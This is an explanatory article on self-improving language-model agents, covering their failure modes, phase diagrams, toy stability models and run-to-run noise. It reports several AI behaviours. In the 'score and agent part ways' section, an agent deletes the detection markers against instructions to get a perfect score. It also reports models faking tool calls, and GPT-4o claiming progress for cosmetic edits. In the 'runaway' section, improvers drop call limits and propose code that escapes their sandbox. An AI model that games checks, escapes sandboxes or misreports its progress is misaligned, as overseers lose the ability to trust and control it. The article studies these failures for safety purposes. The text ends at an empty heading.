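# When self-improving language-model agents become unstable

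## What a self-improving agent changes and how the process can go wrong

A self-improving language-model agent is a program that revises part of itself and then carries on working as the revised version. It is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, which takes in text and produces text in reply. Engineers turn the model into an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop. Software carries out the commands the model writes, feeds back the results, and repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of time. Self-improvement adds a slower cycle, called the self-improvement loop, in which the agent proposes a change to itself, something judges the change, and the accepted version proposes the next one.

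Some self-improvement loops raise an agent's performance for a while and then level off. Others make the agent worse, swing between two versions, or keep editing forever to no effect. An old line of theory holds that a loop could also speed up without limit. Researchers have begun to chart which conditions lead to each outcome, using phase diagrams named after the charts physicists draw for ice, water and steam.

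### What an agent can revise

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it runs alone and answers once. Everything around the model that makes it an agent is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness.

A coding agent that maintains a small shop's website can revise its answers, for example by rereading a function it wrote and fixing a mistake. This is the smallest change it can make. It can also revise its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every task. It can save notes to a memory, such as "the checkout tests need a running database", and add to a library of skills, which are written procedures, often with code attached, that the agent loads when a task requires them. A more ambitious change is to rewrite the scaffold's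 code, including the tools the agent uses to edit files. If its designers allow training, it can also change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces.

These revisions differ in how long they last. A corrected answer helps only with the current task. Some systems adjust the weights while the agent is working, and according to Chen and colleagues, these updates last about a session. Changes to prompts, memories, skills and scaffold code last until someone removes them, as do weight changes from a proper training run. Only lasting changes can compound, because they make the next round start from a different agent. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of a self-improving system, which must run without continuous human correction and reuse the results of earlier rounds in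 later ones.

Mistakes also outlast the task when an agent saves them as skills, and a bad skill in a library that several agents share can spread to all of them.

### One round of the loop

Suppose the shop's agent receives a complaint that late-night orders show the wrong delivery date. It rewrites the function that sets the date, but a test fails because the new code uses the server's local time while the rest of the project uses UTC, the global time standard. A self-improving agent then repairs the function and also modifies itself.

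The agent *proposes* a change to itself by reading the record of the failure and drafting a new line for its system prompt: "In this project, use UTC for all times." An evaluator, here a set of automatic tests, then *judges* the line by scoring the agent with and without it on the failed task and twenty older ones. Suppose the agent passes 12 of the older tasks without the line and 13 with it, and now passes the failed task too. The gate is the rule that decides whether a change takes effect. In this example, it *admits* a change that fixes the failure without worsening performance on the older tasks, so the line is added. The loop *continues*, with the new line in the prompt when the agent takes its next task and when it drafts its next edit.

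This round's gain of one extra pass out of twenty is probably within the noise floor, which is the variation between repeated runs when nothing has changed. The rule is also too broad. If a later task requires pickup hours in the customer's own time zone, the agent will follow the rule and fail. It may then delete the rule, which brings back the late-night bug, or keep the rule and reword it every week.

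The UTC line improves the agent's work on its tasks but not its ability to edit itself. A line such as "after a failure, find the first wrong step before proposing a change" might improve both, since it would also shape the agent's next proposal. Theories of acceleration depend on changes like this, which make the agent better at improving itself.

### From the intelligence explosion to self-editing software

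The idea of self-improving machines is much older than language models. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, argued that once a machine is good enough to design a better one, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and these could design better ones still. Good's argument does not specify the size of each improvement, but the outcome depends on it. If every generation gained half as much as the one before, capability would level off.

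Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) gives a precise design for a program that rewrites itself. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code and the goal. It must also show that continuing to search for a different rewrite would not be better, so the machine cannot settle for a merely local improvement. In theory this rules out all harmful edits, but in practice nobody can supply such proofs for a useful agent.

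Language-model systems replaced the proof with a measurement. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program, the improver, that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve. In their notation,

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

where Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of practice tasks. The previous improver appears twice on the right because it is both the tool and the thing under repair. With GPT-4 as the model, average performance on a code-breaking-like puzzle (finding a hidden rule from partly wrong examples) rose over one to three rounds, across five runs. The weights never changed, and for that reason Zelikman and colleagues did not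 call it full recursive self-improvement.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle to a whole coding agent. The agent reads the logs of its own failures, picks a feature to add, edits its own code, and takes a coding test. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive, and later rounds may branch from any of them, including mediocre ones. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agent had added finer editing tools and a step that makes several attempts at a task and chooses among them. One such run took about two weeks. The model's weights and the procedure for choosing which agent to modify next stayed fixed.

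Newer systems can change some of what these left fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task instead of between rounds. Chen and colleagues discuss the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which lets the evaluator evolve along with the agent. They also cite AlphaEvolve, a Google system whose discoveries (faster matrix calculations, better scheduling of data centres) were used in the infrastructure on which Google builds its AI.

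The Darwin Gödel Machine used a handwritten step to turn failure logs into editing instructions, and that step suited only coding. Its most direct successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), makes the improvement procedure itself editable by merging the part that solves tasks and the part that edits the agent into one program that can rewrite both. On a task of predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the median test score over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so much of that gain is less impressive than it looks. A reviewer program from earlier work scores 0.630. A more informative experiment applied the evolved editing procedure to a new field, grading Olympiad mathematics. The original procedure produced a median gain of zero there in 50 rounds, while the evolved one produced a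 substantial gain, nearly all of it from the editing part.

Other designers have instead restricted the loop. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, whose rounds are much like the shop agent's. A fixed program reads the step-by-step record of a failed task, diagnoses which part of the agent's memory system was at fault, and writes a patch for that part alone. The patch takes effect only if it repairs the failure without lowering results on a separate set of tasks. The diagnosis was correct 64.8% of the time when the program had the full record, and 13.0% when it had only the result. On retail customer-service tasks, Recuris raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.3% to 76.1%. The comparison is between the complete memory system and the plain agent, so it does not show how much repeated rounds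 contributed.

### Five outcomes

The simplest way to tell the outcomes apart is to track the agent's pass rate, the share of tasks it solves, after each round. The figures below are invented and assume a noise floor of about two percentage points.

| Outcome | Pass rate in rounds 0 to 6 (%) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 40, 52, 58, 61, 63, 64, 64 | Each gain is smaller than the last |
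| Degradation | 60, 57, 53, 50, 46, 41, 37 | A fall too large for chance |
| Oscillation | 50, 61, 49, 62, 50, 61, 50 | Repeated swings |
| Churn | 55, 56, 54, 55, 56, 55, 54 | Edits continue, results stay put |
| Runaway improvement | 10, 12, 15, 19, 24, 30, 37 | Gains do not shrink |

*Saturation* means that the gain from each further round shrinks toward zero. Zhang and colleagues saw it in a control experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the original agent, rather than its improved versions, made all the edits. Scores rose early, but the gains tapered off quickly.

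*Degradation* is a fall in true performance over rounds of self-revision, beyond what chance would produce. STOP degraded when Zelikman and colleagues ran it with weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. One cause was edits, such as replacing random bits of text, that did little harm to a short solution but wrecked the improver's longer code. The damaged improver then had to carry out the next round.

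In *oscillation*, an agent alternates repeatedly between better and worse versions, or between opposite strategies. Stroganov (2026) observed the second form in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, where six models rewrote their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. In one run, Gemini-3 Pro was told to make itself happier. It became "the Weaver", rejected that for "the Gardener", moved on to "the Resonator" and "the Prism", and then returned to earlier characters, with the main ones recurring every four or five versions. Stroganov did not measure whether its answers also got better and worse.

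*Churn* is continued revision that neither improves nor harms measured behaviour and does not stop by itself. Its pass rates in the table look the same as those at the end of a saturated loop, so to tell the two apart, an observer also has to check whether the agent is still changing itself. A loop can start to churn after it saturates.

*Runaway improvement* means gains that do not shrink from round to round because each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. The definition includes the cause because an engineer who doubled the computing budget every round might produce the same row of figures without runaway improvement. The row is also too short to distinguish runaway improvement from early saturation, since the next numbers could be 43, 47, 49 and 50. A fixed test can never show runaway improvement for long because no pass rate can exceed 100%.

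### When the score and the agent part ways

All these definitions concern true performance, but a loop can act only on its evaluator's output. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how the two can differ. The model inside their coding agent sometimes wrote out a fake tool call with fake results instead of using the tool. They used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this, with a top score of 2.0. To detect fake calls, their program inserted special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, then looked for those markers in the model's own text. One version reached the perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions. The fake calls continued, but the detector could no longer find them. Another version scored 1.67 without cheating, and ranking by score alone would have placed it lower.

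Scores can also rise by accident. In STOP, by Zelikman and colleagues, a revised program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. The scoring formula then counted more correct answers than there were questions, giving an "accuracy" of over 1000%. A score that high is obviously wrong, but one inflated to 70% would not be.

Conversely, an agent can keep changing itself without behaving differently. Stroganov instructed GPT-4o to create a better version of itself and extended one run to see whether it would ever declare itself finished. He ended the experiment after it had rewritten its prompt 101 times. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words, and roughly 30% of its distinct words were new each time. GPT-4o described version 50 as a significant improvement, but it had kept the eight sections of version 49 and changed their labels, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and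 "Innovative" with "Pioneering".

To test whether GPT-4o's changes were real improvements, Stroganov sampled 20 of them. For each, he generated one answer under the older prompt and one under the newer, then had a judge compare the two blind, in both orders. In all 20 cases the judge's choice changed with the order, meaning it could not tell the answers apart. The judge was GPT-4o working under the older prompt, and a more capable judge might have noticed a difference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's reports of progress at every step.

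GPT-5.1 did worse in the same test, with the newer version losing eight comparisons, winning three and drawing seven. These results alone only suggest degradation that the model did not detect. If the two versions were equally good, the eleven comparisons that weren't draws would still split at least this unevenly more than one time in five.

### Three meanings of "runaway"

People call a self-improving system "runaway" when they mean quite different things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

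*Accelerating capability* is Good's intelligence explosion, and it is the only one of the three that "runaway improvement" refers to. The hyperagent experiments are the most relevant to it, because in them an agent did get better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown self-accelerating or unbounded improvement. Their tests were finite, the underlying model did not change, and people had fixed the evaluation method in advance.

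GPT-4o *never stopped revising*, though its ability stayed flat as far as anyone could measure. Endless revision wastes money and leaves a long trail of changes for anyone who later has to work out why the agent behaves as it does.

*Drift away from intended behaviour* does not require speed or many rounds. The program that deleted its markers did so in two edits. STOP shows how selection can push in this direction. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce a limit on the number of model calls, most early programs still respected it, but those that ignored it scored higher, so the improver selected them. Later versions often dropped the written limits for "simplification". In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 revisions of the original improver, and 0.42% of them contained code that would run outside the sandbox meant to contain it. Adding a warning did not reduce the rate. These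 were all first-round proposals, so the figure measures how often such edits are proposed. How many would be accepted depends on the evaluator and the gate.

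## How a phase diagram of self-improvement is built

A phase diagram is a map of the forms a substance takes under different conditions. On the diagram for water, temperature runs along one axis and pressure along the other, and lines separate the regions of ice, liquid water and steam. Someone who knows the temperature and pressure can tell which form the water takes without knowing anything about individual molecules. The line between liquid and steam slopes because water's boiling point falls as pressure drops, from 100 °C at sea level to about 70 °C on top of Mount Everest.

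Temperature and pressure are the *control parameters*, the conditions that an experimenter sets. Physicists also need an *order parameter*, a measured quantity that distinguishes one phase from another. Density works for water, since steam at sea level is about 1,600 times less dense than the liquid. For a magnet, physicists usually choose magnetisation, which *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses as its example. Iron's magnetisation falls as the metal warms and is zero above about 770 °C.

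Some borders on a phase diagram don't fully separate two phases. The line between liquid water and steam ends at 374 °C and about 218 times normal air pressure. A chemist can turn liquid water into steam without boiling it by changing the temperature and pressure along a path around that endpoint, and the water's density changes smoothly. Researchers who map self-improving agents therefore have to find out where one outcome changes to another and whether the change is abrupt or gradual.

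### Choosing what to vary and what to measure

For an agent, the control parameters are settings of the self-improvement loop, such as how much of itself the agent may rewrite in one round, how often the evaluator is wrong, or how strict the gate is. A two-dimensional diagram can show only two of these, so the experimenter holds everything else fixed, including the model, the tasks and the starting prompt. Revision size and evaluator noise are a sensible choice because the condition for expected improvement in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) depends on both.

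When an agent trains its own weights, an experimenter can easily set the revision size with the learning rate. Prompt edits have no equivalent setting. The experimenter could count changed lines, but one changed line ("never issue refunds") can matter more than fifty others, and measuring edits another way might change the phase diagram.

Change in pass rate per round can serve as an order parameter that separates improvement from degradation, but its average is near zero both for an agent that alternates between 50% and 61% and for one that churns. To tell all five outcomes apart, an experimenter has to record the trend in pass rate, the size of its swings, and whether the agent is still editing itself.

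A poorly chosen order parameter can make a complete failure look like a success. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (2026) tested Pythia, a program that repeatedly rewrites the prompts of a symptom detector. The detector's sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, swung between 1.0 and 0.0 from one iteration to another. One of the symptoms, brain fog from Long COVID, was present in only 3% of cases, so a version that never reported it would still score 97% if accuracy were the order parameter. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a Massachusetts General Hospital article on the same work, also warns that standard metrics hide the problem.

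### Filling the grid and drawing the line

The experimenter then runs the agent several times at every combination of settings. Testing ten values of each of two parameters, with ten repeats per combination, takes 1,000 runs. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks, so 1,000 runs of that length would take 38 years one after another. Most researchers therefore test few combinations or replace the agent with a simulation.

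*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) mapped a much simpler loop. A small language model takes in a fixed prompt and a weighted average of all the words it might output next, then produces a new average, which becomes the next input. The model itself doesn't change, so this is feedback without self-improvement. Jones varied the randomness of the word choice and the strength of a fixed push to the model's internal state, on a grid of 512 by 512 cells. About 30% of the cells were chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until the output is unpredictable. Most of the others settled into repeating text, and 4.4% passed neither the test for chaos nor the test for repetition. Chaotic and repeating cells lay side by side in stripes and small islands, many of which a ten-by-ten grid would have missed.

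Jones also proved that two different repeating loops exist at the same setting, and the starting state determines which one the model ends up in. A map with one colour per cell cannot show this, so some of the repeat runs should start from different versions of the agent.

The number of repeats also matters, and unstable regions may need more. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, 173 of 192 chaotic loops in the smallest model produced different text, but only 7 of 192 periodic ones did. However, budgets often determine how many repeats are run. In *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, Wang (2026) planned to test whether run-to-run variation shrinks as an agent's skill library grows. Wang considered ten runs per library size adequate and six marginal, but had the quota for only two.

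The experimenter needs a rule for drawing the boundary from the results, such as "more than half of the runs oscillate". A boundary that moves a long way under a slightly different rule is of little use. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) gives a good example of how to check this. It compares trained and untrained networks, then repeats the analysis with narrower cells, wider cells and a shorter range of data, each time using 200 random resamples to estimate the error. The trained and untrained networks stayed on opposite sides of the dividing line every time.

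Sometimes a boundary can be calculated from quantities that are easier to measure. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* does this for models that recheck their own answers. Let A be the share of answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that a round of checking repairs, and i the share of right answers that it spoils. A round gains (1 − A)c and loses Ai, so checking helps only when

c/i > A/(1 − A)

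A model that repairs 12% of its wrong answers and spoils 4% of its right ones has a repair-to-spoil ratio of 3. Its accuracy rises if it starts at 70%, where the threshold is 2.3, and falls if it starts at 80%, where the threshold is 4. In both cases accuracy ends up at 75%.

The formula covers corrected answers, which don't outlast the task. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same approach to lasting changes. It derives how strongly a corrupted memory must feed back into new errors before the memory's healthy state becomes unstable, then measures the quantities in the formula on an agent that answers database questions.

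### A toy agent with one error

The following model is an illustration, not a description of any real agent. Suppose the shop agent has a single habit to adjust, its generosity with refunds. Let e be the error in that habit, positive when the agent is too generous and negative when it is too strict. From one round to the next,

e(t+1) = (1 − hg)e(t) + h·noise

Here h is the step size, the fraction of the reported error that the agent tries to correct in one round, and g measures how strongly the feedback tracks the true error. At g = 1 the feedback is right on average, at g = 0 it is unrelated to the error, and below zero it points in the wrong direction. The noise averages zero and is multiplied by h because the agent responds to it as it does to real feedback.

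Without noise, each round multiplies the error by 1 − hg, so after t rounds the error is (1 − hg)ᵗ times its initial value. The error shrinks if the multiplier's absolute value is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If the multiplier is negative, the error also changes sign every round.

| hg | Multiplier | Error in rounds 0 to 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | Growing error in one direction |
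| 0.2 | 0.8 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 | Steady approach |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | Damped oscillation |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 | Growing swings |

When hg is between 0 and 1, the multiplier is also between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks steadily. Between 1 and 2, the agent overcorrects, so the error changes sign every round but still shrinks. Above 2, the agent overshoots by more than the previous error, so the error changes sign and grows every round. Below 0, the agent moves away from the target from the first round. At the boundaries, the error stays the same if hg = 0, disappears in one round if hg = 1, and alternates between 10 and −10 forever if hg = 2.

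Noise keeps the error from settling at zero. Its long-run spread follows from the equation. If the noise has variance 1 and the error has settled to a constant variance V, then squaring and averaging both sides gives V = (1 − hg)²V + h², and therefore

V = h / (g(2 − hg))

With g = 1, the variance is 0.11 at h = 0.2, 1 at h = 1, and 9 at h = 1.8. All three agents are stable, and without noise their errors would die out. But the agent with h = 1.8 keeps swinging between too generous and too strict, with a typical error of 3, because each random error in the feedback sets off a new overcorrection. Swings in an agent's history therefore don't prove that it has crossed the stability boundary at h = 2.

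The toy agent has no gate. A gate that rejected every version with a larger error would stop the growing swings, provided the evaluator could detect the error. It would help little when g is negative, because it would probably accept the wrong changes based on the same misleading feedback.

Ordinary weight training follows this equation near a low point of the training error, with the learning rate as h and the curvature of the error surface as g. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that a small model trained close to the limit, with the learning rate times the curvature along its actual steps equal to 2. In several other directions the product was 5% to 14% above 2, and training still did not diverge. A real model has very many directions and a curved error surface, so exceeding 2 in one direction need not make training diverge.

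### What one round of delay does

Suppose now that the tests take so long that each revision responds to the error of the previous version. Leaving out the noise,

e(t+1) = e(t) − hg·e(t−1)

If the error is 10 in two successive rounds and hg = 0.5, the next errors are 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and 0. The delayed agent overshoots because it keeps correcting a mistake it has already fixed. Without delay, the same step size would halve the error every round and never overshoot.

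The new limit comes from solutions in which every round multiplies the error by the same number z, which requires z² − z + hg = 0. This equation has two solutions, whose product is hg. When hg is at most 1/4, both are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error can shrink without swinging. Above 1/4, they are complex numbers of size √(hg), so the error swings and its swings change by a factor of √(hg) per round. The swings die out only if hg is below 1, so one round of delay lowers the limit from 2 to 1. At exactly 1, the error repeats a cycle of six rounds. With hg = 1.2, an agent that gets feedback without delay would almost remove its error in two rounds, while the delayed agent's swings grow by about 10% a round.

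The threshold of 1/4 is a special case of a rule for any delay, cited in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009). With k rounds of delay, swings are avoidable only if hg is at most kᵏ/(k+1)ᵏ⁺¹, which is about 0.15 for two rounds. *At Stability's Edge* (2019) applies the delayed equation to neural networks trained on many machines at once, where corrections arrive late, and concludes that the learning rate should shrink in inverse proportion to the delay. Likewise, if a self-improving agent keeps making revisions while slower, more thorough tests run, each revision has to be smaller.

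### WhyLab's map and its corrections

WhyLab is a set of safety checks for self-improving agents, which an anonymous author described in a 2026 preprint and revised several times. One check looks for drift in the evaluation. A filter rejects updates if a modest hidden cause could explain away their apparent benefit. A damping controller limits the size of updates. WhyLab also comes with a phase diagram of this kind.

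The map covers 384 synthetic conditions and 32 with real language models. According to the preprint's abstracts, h is a step size, and a sharp boundary to instability appears at about h = 0.2. The author calls the unstable behaviour cognitive policy oscillation and defines it as strategy degradation caused by hallucinated feedback. That definition treats oscillation and degradation as one outcome, though they can occur separately.

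The abstracts leave out most of what another engineer would need to use the map, including the unit of h, the other axes, the number of repeats per condition and the measure of oscillation. They also leave out whether the boundary falls in the same place for the language-model conditions as for the synthetic ones. With two axes, 384 conditions allow about 20 values of each, but with four axes they allow only four or five. The 32 language-model conditions can locate a boundary only roughly in either case.

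In the toy model with g = 1, an agent at h = 0.2 is far below its stability limit, but a phase diagram could still show a boundary there for several reasons. The limit falls to 0.2 if the feedback exaggerates every error tenfold (g = 10), and to about 0.21 if feedback arrives seven rounds late. A boundary also appears at h = 0.2 if the experimenter labels an agent unstable once its variance exceeds 0.11, even though the agent's stability does not change there. The published figure is consistent with all three explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

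Based on the phase diagram, WhyLab recommends switching the checks on only in the unstable region. In controlled unstable conditions, the checks reduced oscillation by 76%. In 10,500 episodes on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, they stayed inactive, as WhyLab had predicted for the stable region. The second result is weak support because overly insensitive checks would also have stayed inactive.

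The filter's reported benefit shrank between versions. The second version reported that it cut regressions (cases where an update breaks something that worked before) by 44% on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, in a test designed to mislead the agent about facts it had to keep track of. The p-value was 0.014, or 0.042 after a correction for multiple comparisons. For the third version, the author reanalysed all 20 runs in pairs, with and without the filter, and the reduction fell to 20.9%. The p-value rose to 0.088, which means that if the filter did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. The third version also covered six models, and multiplying the p-value by six, the same kind of correction as before, gives 0.53.

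Only the two Gemini models had fewer regressions with the filter, and the author considered the result for one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, underpowered. On GPT-4o-mini and three open Llama 3 models, the filter either made no difference to regressions or increased them. Accuracy fell on all six models, by between 0.46 and 1.09 standard deviations.

The author traced the differences to how often the filter intervened. At the same threshold, it rejected an average of 0.5 updates per run on one model and 13.75 on another. The fourth version therefore set the threshold separately for each of four models, with a target of 2 rejections per run. This reduced the loss of accuracy on all four models and the harm from regressions on three. On GPT-4o-mini, the filtered agent's excess of regressions over the unfiltered agent fell from 0.80 to 0.40, so the agent still regressed more with the filter than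 without it.

### Moving a boundary from one model to another

None of these corrections changed the phase diagram. The six-model comparison tested a filter with a fixed threshold, and no separate boundaries have been reported for the individual models. But the same filter setting can have different effects on Llama 3.1 and another model, so the same step size may too.

The toy model shows why, since its boundary lies at hg = 2 and the limit on h is therefore 2/g. An agent with g = 0.5 stays stable up to h = 4, while an agent with g = 4, whose feedback exaggerates errors fourfold, becomes unstable at h = 0.5. An engineer who sets h just below 4 because it worked on the first agent will get growing swings on the second. The limit on hg is the same for both agents, but applying it to a new agent requires measuring that agent's g.

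Measurements of real evaluators suggest that such quantities vary a lot. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) estimated how strongly different evaluators pull an adapting agent's preferences. This coupling, which plays a similar role to g but is not identical to it, ranged from 0.00 to 1.18 over eight conditions and 112 runs. A small replication of eight runs gave the opposite result after OpenAI updated GPT-4o without notice, so a boundary may move even when the model's name stays the same.

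WhyLab's calibration is easier than measuring g, but it aims for the same number of rejections on every model, even though a model that proposes more bad updates should have more of them rejected. A better target would be the share of bad updates that get through, but measuring that share requires a reliable way to tell which updates were bad. Some differences between models, such as whether a model ever stops revising itself, may not fit on a phase diagram at all.

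### When a boundary is a phase transition

Papers on agents use "phase transition" for almost any marked change. The term has a narrower meaning in physics. To justify using it, an experimenter would need a grid fine enough to distinguish a jump from a slope, and enough repeats to show that the jump is unlikely to be chance. The experimenter would also need to test systems of different sizes, because only an infinitely large system has a perfectly abrupt transition. A glass of water has so many molecules that the blur is invisible, but in small systems every transition is blurred, and a real one should get sharper as the system gets bigger.

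De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of up to 1,225 identical agents on a square grid. Each agent held the answer "yes" or "no", and the program repeatedly told one agent its four neighbours' answers and asked which answer it wanted. The control parameter was the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's choice of words is. The agents agreed at low temperatures, and agreement usually weakened at higher ones. The group's average answer fluctuated most at temperatures in between.

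The peak in these fluctuations grew with the size of the grid, as it would at a real transition. For phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model, it grew at a rate compatible with the textbook value for a two-dimensional magnet. But De Nobili also measured how much each agent's answer depended on its neighbours, and for phi4-mini this dependence was close to zero. The agents agreed because each had the same bias towards one word, and this bias weakened quickly as the temperature rose. The change was therefore a smooth crossover, although it looked like a transition. The peak occurred at a temperature of about 0.2 for phi4-mini, 0.4 to 0.5 for Llama 3.1, and 1.0 to 1.2 for Mistral.

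The study used about a billion model calls, but its largest grid was only 3.5 times as wide as its smallest. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) had the same limitation and concluded that a reliable answer would require groups at least ten times larger than its budget allowed.

For a single self-improving agent, it isn't clear what size means. It could be the number of skills in a library or the number of tasks. In the toy model, the number of rounds has a similar effect to size. Starting from zero error with g = 1, the variance after five rounds is 12 at h = 1.9, 20 at h = 2 and 33 at h = 2.1, which looks like a gradual increase. After twenty rounds it is 19, 80 and 929. The boundary is at h = 2 in both cases, but a short experiment could not have found it. When a parameter crosses the point at which a steady state becomes unstable, mathematicians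 call the change a *bifurcation*. This term suits a single agent better than "phase transition" because a bifurcation doesn't require a large collection of parts.

Another test looks for *hysteresis*, where a transition happens at a different point depending on the direction of change. For example, pure water can stay liquid when cooled well below 0 °C, but ice melts at 0 °C. To test an agent, an experimenter would raise the step size slowly until the agent begins to swing, then lower it and note where the swings stop. Hysteresis would point to an abrupt transition. If there were none, the transition could still be gradual, like iron's loss of magnetisation.

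*First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026) ran this test on a simulated AI operation with a varying workload. The system collapsed at a load of about 0.50, well before the 0.653 that a simplified calculation had predicted. As the load fell, the system stayed collapsed even below the load at which the calculation predicted recovery, because a backlog had built up. The change was sharper in larger simulated systems. The simulation doesn't measure a working agent, but the gap between 0.50 and 0.653 is a reason to distrust boundaries that rest on calculation alone.

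Hysteresis can also come from inertia alone. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent a numerical mood and measured the gap between its path downwards and its path back. The area of the gap was 0 without any memory of earlier moods, 4.36 with simple memory, and 6.85 and 21.19 with progressively more inertia. The mood was slow to change, but there was no transition. A self-improving agent has a lot of this inertia, because the edits it made at one step size remain when the experimenter returns to the previous step size.

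Repeating the sweep more slowly helps to show how much of the gap is lag. In *Adaptive Quantum Matter* (2025), which simulates a physical system with feedback, the gap nearly closed when the system had time to settle after each change, so most of it was lag. With an agent, the experimenter should also start fresh copies at each step size and check whether they behave like the copy that reached that step size during the sweep.

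Wang's experiment is one of the few that varied a control parameter in a working self-improvement loop and defined beforehand what would count as a jump. The agent edited a library of 50 small shopping skills in a simulated online store, and a gate admitted an edited library only if it scored better on separate tasks. At five levels of strictness, from loosest to strictest, the gate admitted an average of 2.7, 2.7, 2.3, 2.0 and 0.7 edits in ten rounds. Wang had defined a jump as a drop of at least 2.0 between neighbouring levels. The largest drop was 1.3, so Wang classed the response as smooth.

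The individual runs are less clear. Each level had three runs, one per random seed, and for every seed the count fell by two between neighbouring levels. This happened between the second and third levels for one seed and between the fourth and fifth for the other two. Averaging jumps that happen at different levels produces a slope. But with counts this low, chance could easily produce the same pattern, so it isn't possible to tell from these data whether the change is a jump or a slope. The count is also a poor order parameter here, because a stricter gate would be expected to admit fewer edits whether or not the agent's behaviour changed in kind.

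A single peak is even weaker evidence of a phase transition, because a smooth curve can also have a peak. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) uses "phase transition" for the number of skills beyond which adding another does more harm than good. That number is useful to know, but it only marks a peak.

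## Telling a real decline from run-to-run noise

An unchanged language-model agent still scores differently each time it takes the same test. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested one unchanged agent ten times on twenty games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games scored from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of its scores was 3.99 points. With that much noise, two tests of the same agent differ by more than five points over a third of the time, so an agent that edited its prompt between tests could seem to have improved or declined even if the edit had no effect.

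Models that edit themselves don't seem to account for run-to-run noise. Stroganov collected 631 notes in which models explained or assessed changes to their own prompts. In these notes, the models never considered that an apparent gain might be noise, and never ran a test scenario twice to check.

### How a loop magnifies chance

Suppose the shop agent works through 200 tasks and has an even chance of solving each one. Luck alone gives its pass rate a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Now suppose the agent has a memory, and the payment page is equally likely to load or time out on the first task. If it loads, the agent saves a useful note that raises its chance on every later task to 55%. If it times out, the agent wrongly notes that the page is broken, and its chance drops to 45%. The memory raises the standard deviation of the pass rate to 6.1 points.

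Lengthening the test to 2,000 tasks reduces the standard deviation to 1.1 points without memory but only to 5.1 with it, because the first task still determines which note the agent carries through the other 1,999. Averaging out this luck requires more whole runs, each starting with an empty memory.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured both kinds of luck by splitting the variance of a score in two:

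Var(score) = σ² + τ²

Here σ is the noise from testing one finished agent repeatedly, and τ is the spread in true quality between the agents that separate runs produce. Across 1,030 runs of seven self-improvement methods, σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and τ from 0 to 12.3. Zeng and colleagues also tracked τ from round to round on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It started at zero because all runs began with the same agent, and reached 2 to 5 points by the last round.

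### Two memory systems under repeated runs

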